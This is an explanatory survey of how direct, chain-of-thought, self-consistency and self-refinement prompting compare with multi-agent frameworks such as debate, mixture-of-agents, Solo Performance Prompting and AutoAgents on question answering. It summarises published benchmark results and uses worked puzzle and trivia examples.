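# Multi-agent language-model frameworks versus single-model prompting on question answering

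## Direct answers, chain-of-thought, self-refinement and teams of agents

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue any text it receives. A user can ask it a question in plain words and take the first answer, tell it to write out its reasoning before it answers, or tell it to criticise its answer and then rewrite it. Since 2023 researchers have also built multi-agent frameworks. This software runs several instances of a model, gives each its own instructions (often a role, such as "film expert"), and passes messages between them until they produce one answer. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether such a team answers questions better than one model working alone.

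Someone with one model and one question must choose whether to ask for a direct answer, ask for step-by-step reasoning, ask the model to revise its answer, or set up a team of agents. The question might be a logic puzzle or a piece of trivia, such as "Who was the next British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?", which Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023) put to several models as part of a longer task in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*.

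A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to the model. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context is everything the model can read while it writes, meaning the prompt plus its own output so far, and the context window is the maximum size of the context. A model call is one prompt and the output the model returns. The model retains nothing between calls, so if a later call needs something from an earlier one, the surrounding program has to paste it into the new prompt. The methods differ mostly in what the program pastes into each prompt.

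### The questions

Knowledge questions, like the one about Balfour's successor, test whether the model can recall a fact. Multi-hop questions need several linked facts. To name the river that runs through the birthplace of the author of *Frankenstein*, the model has to get from the novel to Mary Shelley, from her to London, and from London to the Thames. A logic puzzle gives the model every fact it needs, and the model has to combine them. Writing out steps may help a model combine facts, but it is less clear how it could supply a fact the model never learned.

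This section also includes school-level maths problems, because the inventors of several methods tested on them. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, class such question sets as non-agentic because the model sees the whole problem at the start and needs nothing from an outside environment. By contrast, a system that browses the web or repairs software must act, look at what happened and adjust.

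The logic puzzles that Wang, Mao and colleagues used typically describe two to five houses, with a different person in each, and ask for a house number. Here is a small one of that type:

> Ana, Ben and Cora each live in a different house in a row of three, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right. One plays the piano, one the violin and one the drums. Ana plays the piano and lives directly to the left of Ben. The drummer lives in house 1. In which house does the violinist live?

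The answer is house 3. Ana is the pianist, so she cannot live in house 1 with the drums. She lives directly left of Ben, so she must be in house 2 and he must be in house 3. That makes Cora the drummer and Ben the violinist. The easy mistake is to forget about the drummer, put Ana in house 1 and Ben in house 2, and answer "2".

### One call

Standard prompting sends the puzzle x to the model M and takes the number it returns as the answer y, so y = M(x).

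Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model for intermediate steps as well as an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method with a prompt containing a few worked examples, each with its reasoning written out, which the model imitates. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, 2022) dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step". For the puzzle, the model would now write that Ana cannot live in house 1, then that she must live in house 2, and so on down to the answer. This is still a single call, but the output is longer, and each step, right or wrong, becomes part of the context from which the model produces the next one.

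Direct answering and chain-of-thought prompting have become more similar since 2022. Models such as Gemini 2.5 write reasoning before they answer even when the prompt does not ask for it. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, measure this text in thinking tokens, which are all the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. With such a model, "standard prompting" describes what the prompt requests but may not accurately describe what the model does.

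### Several calls to one model

Self-consistency runs the same chain-of-thought prompt several times and takes a vote on the answers. A model picks each token from a range of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Without randomness, the chains would be nearly identical, so some is needed to make them differ. If five runs of the puzzle give 3, 2, 3, 3 and 2, a few lines of ordinary code count the answers and return 3. The reasoning behind each answer plays no part in the vote. The chains never interact, so they can all run at once, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

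Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampling 40 chains per question. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than faulty ones do. The puzzle above is not a favorable case because, with only three houses, there are few wrong answers for faulty chains to spread across. The method also needs answers that a program can compare. This is easy with house numbers, but for trivia the program has to count "Campbell-Bannerman" and "Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman" as votes for the same answer.

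Self-Refine, from Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, spends its extra calls one after another. It uses one model and three prompts, for answering, for feedback and for rewriting:

1. Send the question with the answering prompt. Keep the reply as the current answer, and set the iteration count t to 0.
2. Send the question and the current answer with the feedback prompt. Keep the feedback.
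3. If the feedback contains a stop signal, or t has reached its limit, return the current answer and end.
4. Otherwise send the question, all earlier answers and all earlier feedback with the rewriting prompt. Keep the reply as the new current answer, add 1 to t, and go back to step 2.

Madaan and colleagues set a separate rule for each task for when to stop refining, with a maximum of four iterations. The rule can use a score that the feedback prompt tells the model to include. To get feedback that identifies a specific flaw and proposes a specific fix, they put examples of such feedback in the prompt. Wang, Mao and colleagues used a simpler version on their puzzles, with one iteration and a feedback prompt that asks the model to analyse whether the answer is correct and to criticise it if it is not.

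Suppose the model's first answer to the puzzle is "2". With good feedback, it would notice that this answer puts Ana in the drummer's house and change it to 3. But if its first answer were 3, it could also find a fault that isn't there and change the answer to a wrong one. The model has to find its own mistakes without an answer key.

### Debate and mixture-of-agents

In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer separately and then read each other's work. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly used three debaters. Each first solves the puzzle alone, and their answers might be 2, 3 and 3. The program then shows each debater the full solutions of the other two and asks for an updated response. The debater that answered 2 can now check the other two solutions, which both place Ana in house 2, against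 the clues. It can also just go along with the majority, and an observer could not tell from the final answer alone which it had done.

The wording of the prompt affects how long agents debate. In one prompt, Du and colleagues ask for an update "based off the opinion of other agents". Another offers those opinions only "as additional advice", which produced longer debates because the agents gave up their own answers less readily. If the agents still disagree at the end, Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) take a majority vote in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*.

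*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that arranges model calls in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, each answer the question independently. Every model in the next layer receives the question and all of those answers, with an instruction to combine them into one better reply and a warning that some may be biased or incorrect. The last layer needs only one model, the aggregator, whose reply is the final answer. If three proposers answer 2, 3 and 3, the aggregator reads their solutions and writes its own, which could match the minority answer or none of them, whereas self-consistency would take the majority answer.

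The default mixture-of-agents set-up used six different models as proposers. One model can also fill every role, so that the proposals differ only through random sampling, which suits someone with a single model. Prompts stay shorter than in debate because each model reads only the question and the previous layer's outputs. A debater keeps the earlier rounds in its context, which grows with each round.

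### Counting the calls

The methods differ considerably in how much work the model must do. The example column shows the smallest commonly used set-ups.

| Method | What a later call reads | Calls in general | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | (no later call) | 1 | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought | (no later call) | 1 | 1 |
| Self-consistency | only the question | one per sample | 5 samples: 5 |
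| Self-Refine | the question, earlier answers and feedback | 1 + 2 × iterations | 1 iteration: 3 |
| Debate | the question, the debater's own earlier answers, the others' answers | debaters × rounds | 3 debaters, 2 rounds: 6 |
| Mixture-of-agents | the question and the previous layer's answers | proposers × (layers − 1) + 1 | 3 proposers, 2 layers: 4 |

The number of calls grows quickly in larger versions. Self-Refine takes five calls for two iterations and nine for four, though it stops after two calls if the first feedback contains the stop signal. The configuration with five proposers and four layers that Wunderlich and colleagues examined takes 16 calls.

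Papers on debate number the rounds differently. The illustrations by Du and colleagues label the opening answers "Round 1", so three debaters and two rounds make six calls, as in the table. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does not count the opening answers as a round, so its "round 1" comes to six responses in total and its "round 2" to nine. Anyone comparing debate with self-consistency at an equal number of samples needs to know which convention a paper uses, since three extra samples are a nontrivial advantage.

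The number of calls is also only a rough measure of computation. One call may produce a single digit and another several thousand tokens of reasoning, and late calls in a debate have much longer inputs than early ones. Tran and Kiela therefore fix a budget of thinking tokens, which a single model gets in one call and a team divides among its members. Tool use multiplies the number of calls. If each agent may run its loop up to k times, n agents that debate for d rounds may need d × n × k calls, according to the formulas of Kim and colleagues.

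### Where one agent ends and several begin

Researchers do not classify a system as multi-agent just because it makes more than one model call. Kim and colleagues define a single-agent system as one model instance controlling one sequential loop, whether or not it uses tools, writes out steps or reflects on its own output. A multi-agent system has several agents that communicate through messages or a shared memory. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, though they note that systems can be multi-agent to different degrees. Tran and Kiela emphasize that a single agent reasons within one unified context, while the members of a team each hold part of the context and must share the rest through generated text.

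By these definitions, standard prompting and chain-of-thought are clearly single-agent, and debate and mixture-of-agents are clearly multi-agent. Self-Refine counts as single-agent because one loop carries the whole history forward, but this classification is less certain. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026) describes a multi-agent system as two or more models with distinct roles "such as generation, refinement, or validation", which are roughly the roles of Self-Refine's three prompts.

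Self-consistency is harder to classify. Jwalapuram and colleagues use a five-sample vote as their main single-agent baseline, and Wunderlich and colleagues also classify the method as single-agent, which makes sense because the samples exchange no messages. But Du and colleagues label a majority vote over several answers "Multi-Agent (Majority)", and Kim and colleagues count as multi-agent a design in which the agents work in isolation and a final step only joins their outputs. The same procedure, or a very similar one, can therefore appear on either side of a comparison. Treating self-consistency as single-agent is both more common and more useful, because the comparison then isolates the effect of exchanging messages.

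Personas also blur the line between one agent and several. Wang, Mao and colleagues propose Solo Performance Prompting, in which the model names a cast of characters for the question and then writes their entire discussion in one output. For the puzzle, a "Logic Puzzle Expert" might remark on the drummer's house before an "AI Assistant" proposes an answer. The output reads like a team's discussion, with proposals, criticism and revision, but in terms of calls and context there is only one agent. The characters share a single context, and each one "speaks" with everything said earlier in view, so they cannot form independent opinions as debaters do in their opening round.

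*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, one model can simulate a team of agents that all run on that model, as they do in most current systems. The paper defines an agent by its model, the system prompt that sets its role, and the tools it may use. The single model takes on each agent's system prompt in turn within one conversation. This produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents would if the tools are deterministic, the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and the tool results, and the model generates text deterministically or with shared randomness. The result holds because the model receives the same prompt and history at every step in both versions.

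The proof depends on the assumption that every agent reads the same running history. This suits a team that works in sequence, such as a planner followed by a solver and then a checker. It does not suit the opening round of a debate, where the value of the answers depends on each agent not having seen the others' answers. The proof also doesn't cover teams that mix different models. AutoAgents, which generates a set of agents with assigned roles and a plan for each task, is multi-agent by any of the definitions above, but how much it differs from one model playing several roles depends on what each agent can read.

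## Tests of chain-of-thought and self-refinement on a single model

How much a team of agents can add depends on how well a single model does alone. In 2022, step-by-step reasoning greatly raised scores on maths problems but helped much less on other questions. Many models now reason without being asked, so telling them to adds little. Having a model revise its own answers has had more mixed results, and some of the best came from tests that gave the model help it would not normally have.

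### Where chain-of-thought helped

In 2022, most models answered without reasoning first unless the prompt led them to. Wei and colleagues tested prompts containing eight examples on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), solved 17.9% of the problems when the examples gave only answers and 56.9% when they included the reasoning. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought and scored lower than with answer-only examples. On problems that need a single step, the gain was very small or negative even for large models.

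Kojima got much of this effect from the sentence "Let's think step by step". It raised the accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the time, from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, compared with 48.7% with the eight worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, the same sentence lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, the result depended on the phrase used to ask for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8% with one phrase and fell from 54.3% to 52.3% with another.

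Many papers then used chain-of-thought on all sorts of questions. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, went through the 4,642 papers of three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared it with direct answering, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logical reasoning. On everything else together, accuracy went from 56.1% to 56.8%. They also ran their own tests, with 14 models and 20 sets of questions:

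| Type of question | Direct answer (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic and formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The 4.2-point gain on knowledge questions probably overstates how much chain-of-thought helps with recall, because the category includes MMLU, whose exam questions cover mathematics as well as history and law. As much as 95% of the gain on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output. MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions with short answers, showed no overall gain.

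Chain-of-thought did not always help with logic puzzles either. The LSAT, the US law-school admission test, used to include analytical-reasoning questions, which ask for an arrangement that fits a list of clues, like the puzzle about Ana, Ben and Cora. In the results of Sprague and colleagues, average accuracy over the 14 models was about 26% for direct answers and 28% for chain-of-thought. Guessing among the five options would give 20%. So in 2024, writing out steps was not enough for puzzles that the models could barely solve.

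### Why written steps help with calculation

Wei and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought prompting improves accuracy on maths simply because a longer output gives the model more computation before it commits to an answer. They had the model print a row of dots as long as the equation it would need, and accuracy stayed at about the level of standard prompting. They also tested whether the prompt merely helps the model recall relevant knowledge, in which case reasoning written after the answer should help too. It did not. The model needed the intermediate results in its context before it produced the answer.

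Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, which was a Python program for maths and a set of logical formulas for logic. Writing a plan and answering immediately produced little of the gain, most of which came when the model also worked through the plan step by step. Handing the plan to software, such as a Python interpreter or a theorem prover, did better still in most settings. This fits the houses puzzle, where translating the clues is easy but keeping track of who can still live where is hard.

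A model that never learned the name of Balfour's successor cannot work it out by a comparable calculation. But recent work suggests that reasoning helps when a model has learned a fact and still fails to produce it.

### What the instruction adds now

All these gains are measured against prompts that do not ask for reasoning, so they depend on how the model responds to those prompts. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, examined 20 published comparisons and found that 16 of them did nothing to prevent the model from reasoning in the supposedly direct condition. They then measured two kinds of direct answer. For a "requested" answer, the prompt asks for the final answer without working. For a "forced" answer, the experimenters write the opening of the reply and cut the model off after 16 more tokens.

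Many models did not comply with the request. Across 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), the requested answers ran past 16 tokens on 43% of GSM8K questions, and 63% of those long answers contained a reasoning step. The most accurate model in the study was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. Chain-of-thought raised its accuracy on competition maths problems by 2.7 points over its requested answers and 16.0 points over its forced ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of logic and language tasks, the gains were 8.0 and 16.2 points.

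The smaller figures are more useful for choosing between two prompts, because they come from asking for a short answer and accepting whatever the model writes. The larger figures are closer to the value of the reasoning itself. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, the median gain from chain-of-thought was only 0.7 points. Forced answers may also become the only way to get a direct baseline, since the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

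Chain-of-thought prompting with worked examples, the original form of the method, can now lower a model's accuracy. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on GSM8K. Mathstral, which its developer tuned for mathematics, scored 83.8% with only the problem in the prompt and 86.1% with "Let's think step by step", but no more than 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset. They suggest that the examples impose a foreign style and format that distract the model. The short instruction also raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by about two points, and it added 14 points for Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model that often gave its answer before its reasoning. They also note that a paper that uses worked examples as its baseline can make a new method look better than it is.

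In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models trained to reason, and scores changed by about a point. GPT-5.2 went from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA (trivia questions), from 57.0% to 58.1% on Natural Questions (questions from real Google searches), and from 90.4% to 91.6% on competition maths. The three smaller models also improved slightly on the two knowledge sets, but their maths scores dropped by half a point to a point.

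### Reasoning and recall

Ma and Hewitt also forced the three smaller models to leave their reasoning blank. Scores fell by an average of 6.9 points on the two knowledge sets, and GPT-OSS-20B fell from 60.1% to 45.2% on TriviaQA. These drops are far larger than the gain on knowledge questions in the 2024 tests. One possible reason is that those tests were mostly multiple choice, where the right answer is in the prompt, while a trivia question requires the model to produce the answer.

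*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why reasoning helps with questions that have only one step. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model whose reasoning can be switched on and off. The researchers first replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was still higher than with reasoning off, rising from 20.6% to 26.2% on a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a simpler set. The 2022 test with dots found no such benefit, but it used maths problems and older models.

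The filler did not recover the whole gain. The researchers then extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning, deleted any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain. Recalling related facts apparently makes the right one easier to recall. For the question about Balfour, a model might first recall that he resigned in 1905 and that the Liberals then formed a government, which makes Campbell-Bannerman easier to recall. Recalling facts this way can also mislead the model, since chains that contained invented facts ended in wrong answers more often.

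Longer reasoning does not reliably improve accuracy on factual questions. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that on the same 1,000 questions, longer reasoning consistently raised accuracy only for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that both GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash made up more answers as they reasoned longer. When Ma and Hewitt trained GPT-OSS-20B to reason better about trivia, it improved from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, which asks for much more obscure facts. A model of that size probably never stored most of those facts.

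### Self-Refine and the problem of finding one's own errors

Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks, and the gain depended heavily on the task. In conversation, judges preferred GPT-4's refined reply 74.6% of the time and its first reply 25.4% of the time. These figures are shares of a head-to-head vote, not accuracy scores. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence that included 20 to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15.0% to 45.0%. On maths problems, its score rose from 92.9% to 93.1%.

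Madaan and colleagues attribute the maths result to the feedback. A chain of reasoning with one wrong operation still looks consistent, and ChatGPT's feedback on maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain grew to more than five points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong.

Other early papers had reported large gains from revision on reasoning questions, and Huang and colleagues traced these to the same kind of outside help. The programs in those papers compared each answer with the answer key and stopped revising once the answer was right. This rule keeps correct answers from becoming wrong and gives the model extra attempts only at the questions it missed. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and then without the answer key.

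| Model and test | First answer (%) | Revised with the answer key (%) | Revised twice without it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Access to the answer key could account for most of the gain. CommonsenseQA has five options, so a program that guessed at random among the options it had not yet tried, with two extra attempts, would correct half of all wrong answers (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2). That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

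The GPT-4 rows are based on samples of 100 or 200 questions, so a difference of two points is only two to four answers. The drop for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA is too large to be due to chance. Huang and colleagues note that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so a prompt to look for problems pushes the model towards one of them. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed its answer, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

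Some of the gain on writing tasks also came from differences between prompts. In the task with the list of concepts, Self-Refine's feedback prompt explained what the sentence needed more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues reran the task with the original prompts, Self-Refine raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1% using seven calls. When they moved the fuller instructions into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8%, and revising that answer lowered the score to 75.1%.

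### When a second pass pays

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for this trade-off. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

Revision raises accuracy only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the model's initial accuracy, r is the share of its wrong answers that revision corrects, and h is the share of its right answers that revision spoils. For a model that is right half the time, r only has to exceed h. For a model that is right 90% of the time, r must be more than nine times h. Llama-3.1-70B had an initial accuracy of 89% on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Revision corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but because it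 had many more right answers than wrong ones, it lost 159 right answers and gained 122.

Zhang ran 29 open-weight models on three tests. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Some of the gains were very large. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, improved by 25.5 points on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0%. But Pushkin and colleagues had measured 67.3% for the same model when the prompt contained only the problem, so Zhang's first call probably left the model little room to work through the problem, and the second call recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

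Newer and stronger models correct themselves somewhat better than the title *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* suggests. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback and found that revision helped on every benchmark when results were pooled across models. The gains were largest on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. But on the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 12.75% of all answers and changed 13.25% from right to wrong.

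The houses puzzle is fairly close to a SAT problem if the model has written down who lives where, because it can then check each clue against the arrangement. It cannot do this if it has written only "2". In trivia, the model can check "Campbell-Bannerman" only against the same memory that produced it. On questions without a single right answer, revising can lower the score. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

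Stav and colleagues compared revised answers only with first answers. They did not test whether using the extra calls to sample more answers for a vote would have helped more, and unlike Tran and Kiela, they did not hold the number of tokens equal.

### Outside checks, training and revision within one call

One way to make revision more dependable is to let the model consult something other than its own judgement. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compares correction by the model alone with correction that draws on external resources, and finds that using external resources gives more consistent results across datasets. For a trivia question, the resource could be a search engine, which supplies the missing fact and a way to check the answer.

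A model can also be trained to correct itself. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method called SCoRe, which rewards a model when its second attempt improves on its first. On competition maths, the trained model's second attempt was 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. Training raised the share of wrong answers the model fixed from 9.5% to 14.5%. It had a larger effect on the share of correct answers the model changed to wrong ones, which fell from 15.8% to 1.4%.

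Reasoning models already do some revising within a single call, because they often reach a candidate answer and then review it. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the first candidate with the final answer in eight such models and concludes that the first one largely determines the result. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on difficult ones, where reflection would be more useful. This may partly explain why a separate revision call added little for the strongest models that Stav and colleagues tested. Gemini 3 Pro Preview went from 80.9% to 82.3% on the free-answer part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, while the weaker DeepSeek V3.1 went from 35.3% to 47.0%.

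## How the frameworks assign roles and plan the work

Self-Refine gives a model different jobs. Role-based frameworks also give it identities and divide the task into steps. The theory is that a model addressed as a "film expert" will recall or notice things it would miss as a general assistant. In Solo Performance Prompting (SPP), the model does all of this in a single reply, while AutoAgents and XAgents spread the work over many calls. In other systems, a person or an automated search chooses the team.

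Most of the examples below come from Trivia Creative Writing, a task that Wang, Mao and colleagues invented. The model receives a topic and five or ten trivia questions, and must write a short story on the topic that includes all the answers. The question about Balfour's successor came from one of these tasks, in which the story was about Harry Potter.

### SPP: a cast of experts in one reply

The SPP prompt opens with a short instruction to identify the participants who could help and to have them collaborate over several rounds. Two worked demonstrations follow, and then the new task. Apart from the formatting instructions, the prompt is the same for every task. The model's reply goes through these stages:

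1. It lists the participants. One is always "AI Assistant (you)", which acts as the leader.
2. It writes a remark from each of the other participants, giving knowledge or advice that bears on the task. This is the brainstorming stage.
3. It drafts an answer as the leader.
4. It writes each participant's feedback on the draft.
5. It revises the draft as the leader, and repeats stages 4 and 5 until every participant is satisfied.

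The formula for the method, put into words, is

answer = M(prompt + task + cast + remarks + n × [draft + feedback])

where M is the model, "+" joins pieces of text end to end, and n is the number of drafts. A person supplies only the prompt and the task. The model writes everything after that. Chain-of-thought prompting has the same form, with ordinary reasoning steps in place of the cast, remarks and drafts, so SPP amounts to a chain of thought written as a dialogue.

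The first demonstration in the prompt is a Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to get 24. The numbers are 6, 12, 1 and 1, and the participants are the AI Assistant and a Math Expert. The assistant first proposes (12 / (1 + 1)) × 6, which the expert calculates as 36. The second attempt, (6 + 1 + 1) × (12 / 4), equals 24 but uses a 4 that is not among the numbers. The third, 6 × (1 − 1) + 12, equals 12, and the expert suggests changing the minus sign to a plus, which gives 6 × (1 + 1) + 12 = 24.

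The second demonstration is a seven-line poem about quantum computers for a ten-year-old, with lines whose first letters must spell "CHATGPT". The assistant works with a Poet, a Computer Scientist and a Ten year old child. The child does not know the word "perplex", so the assistant rewrites the poem in simpler words. Wang, Mao and colleagues included this example partly to show that a participant can represent the audience instead of a field of knowledge.

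Every objection in these two transcripts is correct, and the final version is always better than the first. They give the model no example of an expert objecting to a right answer or a leader rejecting bad advice. This could be a weakness on questions with one right answer, since Huang and colleagues found that models told to look for problems often replaced right answers with wrong ones.

One of the published examples asks for a story that combines facts about the Legend of Zelda games, the Harry Potter films and the singer Jay Chou's albums. The story must mention the last song on Chou's second album. GPT-4 listed a "Jay Chou Fan" among the participants, and this persona named the song, "An Jing" ("Silence"), in the brainstorming stage. The leader then wrote the story, and the fan checked that it included the song.

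Brainstorming put the fact in the context before the first draft, which may be why it helps. Gekhman and colleagues later found that a model recalls a fact more easily after writing down related ones, and a remark from a suitable expert could have the same effect. The fan's later check can confirm that "An Jing" appears in the story, but it is not independent evidence that this is the right song. Wang, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that a persona with the right specialism may still give a wrong answer, and that they do not know how much a persona improves a model's knowledge of a field.

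SPP also depends on the model writing the whole conversation by itself. For the Harry Potter story with the Balfour question, Llama2-13b-chat (a smaller open-weight model) produced a sensible set of roles, consisting of a Harry Potter Expert, a Music Expert, a History Expert and a Medical Expert. It then wrote "Start collaboration!" and stopped, as if someone else would continue the conversation.

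Wang, Mao and colleagues suggested that, with a larger budget than SPP's single call, a leader could pick several expert agents, each with its own working memory, to solve the task together. AutoAgents, also from 2023, is close to that design.

### AutoAgents: a new team and plan for each task

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *AutoAgents*, split the work into a drafting stage, which produces a team and a plan, and an execution stage, which carries out the plan. Four agents are the same for every task. The Planner writes the team and the plan, the Agent Observer criticises the team, and the Plan Observer criticises the plan. The Action Observer manages the execution. The Planner generates all the other agents for the task at hand, and must specify four things for each:

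- The prompt gives the agent's identity, consisting of a profile (such as a job title), a goal and constraints.
- The description adds detail about its expertise, which the observers use to judge whether it suits the task.
- The toolset lists the tools it may use, from a fixed collection. Agents do not get every tool because too many make it harder for them to choose.
- The suggestions advise it on how to do the work, for example what form the output should take and which earlier results to use.

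Under the Planner's prompt, each expert should have a clear responsibility and not too many tasks, and no two should have the same function. Every team must include a Language Expert without tools, and the last step of every plan must have this expert answer the user's original question. The framework generates the rest of the team.

The full procedure, in plain steps, is as follows:

1. The Planner writes a first team and a first plan. Each step of the plan names the agent or agents responsible, the input they need and the output they should produce.
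2. The Agent Observer checks the team for missing information, unsuitable agents, and redundant or missing roles. The Planner revises the team.
3. The Plan Observer checks that every step has an agent and that the steps together complete the task. The Planner revises the plan.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the observers have no more suggestions, or for at most three rounds.
5. The Action Observer picks the next step of the plan, extracts the earlier results that the step needs, and hands both to the responsible agent or agents.
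6. An agent working alone thinks, plans and produces some output, then reads its own output and continues until the step is complete. Chen and colleagues call this self-refinement. If several agents share the step, they take turns in a fixed order, each reading what the others have written, until they agree. This is collaborative refinement. Either process can run at most five times.
7. The framework stores the result, and the Action Observer moves to the next step. The output of the last step is the answer.

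Three kinds of memory determine what each agent reads. Short-term memory holds the intermediate thoughts and results of the current step, and starts empty at each new one. Long-term memory holds the results of all finished steps. Dynamic memory is what the Action Observer selects from long-term memory for a given step. This selection keeps the prompts short, which was important in 2023, when context windows were small. But if the Action Observer leaves out a fact, the next agent may have no way to know about it.

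Chen and colleagues show one run in which the task was a story about the Lion King that included the answers to five questions. Among other things, the model had to name the singer who had a 1960s number one with "Downtown", and the employer of a secretary called Della Street. The Planner produced a plan with four steps:

1. The Historical Facts Expert answers the five questions.
2. The Storytelling Expert works out how to fit the answers into the story and writes a draft.
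3. The Language Expert reviews the draft for grammar, coherence and interest, and revises it if necessary.
4. The Language Expert responds to the user's original request.

The Historical Facts Expert answered Petula Clark, Perry Mason, Jimi Hendrix, Donny Osmond and 20 July 1969, and pointed out a typing error in one of the questions. In the draft, the baboon Rafiki tells the young lion Simba about the human world and compares Della Street's loyalty with that of the hornbill Zazu. The Language Expert decided that no revisions were needed and copied out the story, then copied it out again in the last step.

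Chen and colleagues say the Language Expert's repeated checks guaranteed the story's accuracy. But the instructions for those checks were about language, and one agent had already settled all the facts in step 1. If that agent had named the wrong singer, no later step would have required anyone to check the name.

SPP would handle the same task in one reply. The model might list a space historian, a music fan and a television fan, have each supply the answers in its field, write the story as the leader, and then have each expert check the draft. The experts would therefore see the story before it was final, whereas the Historical Facts Expert in the AutoAgents run never saw a draft because the plan gave that agent only the first step.

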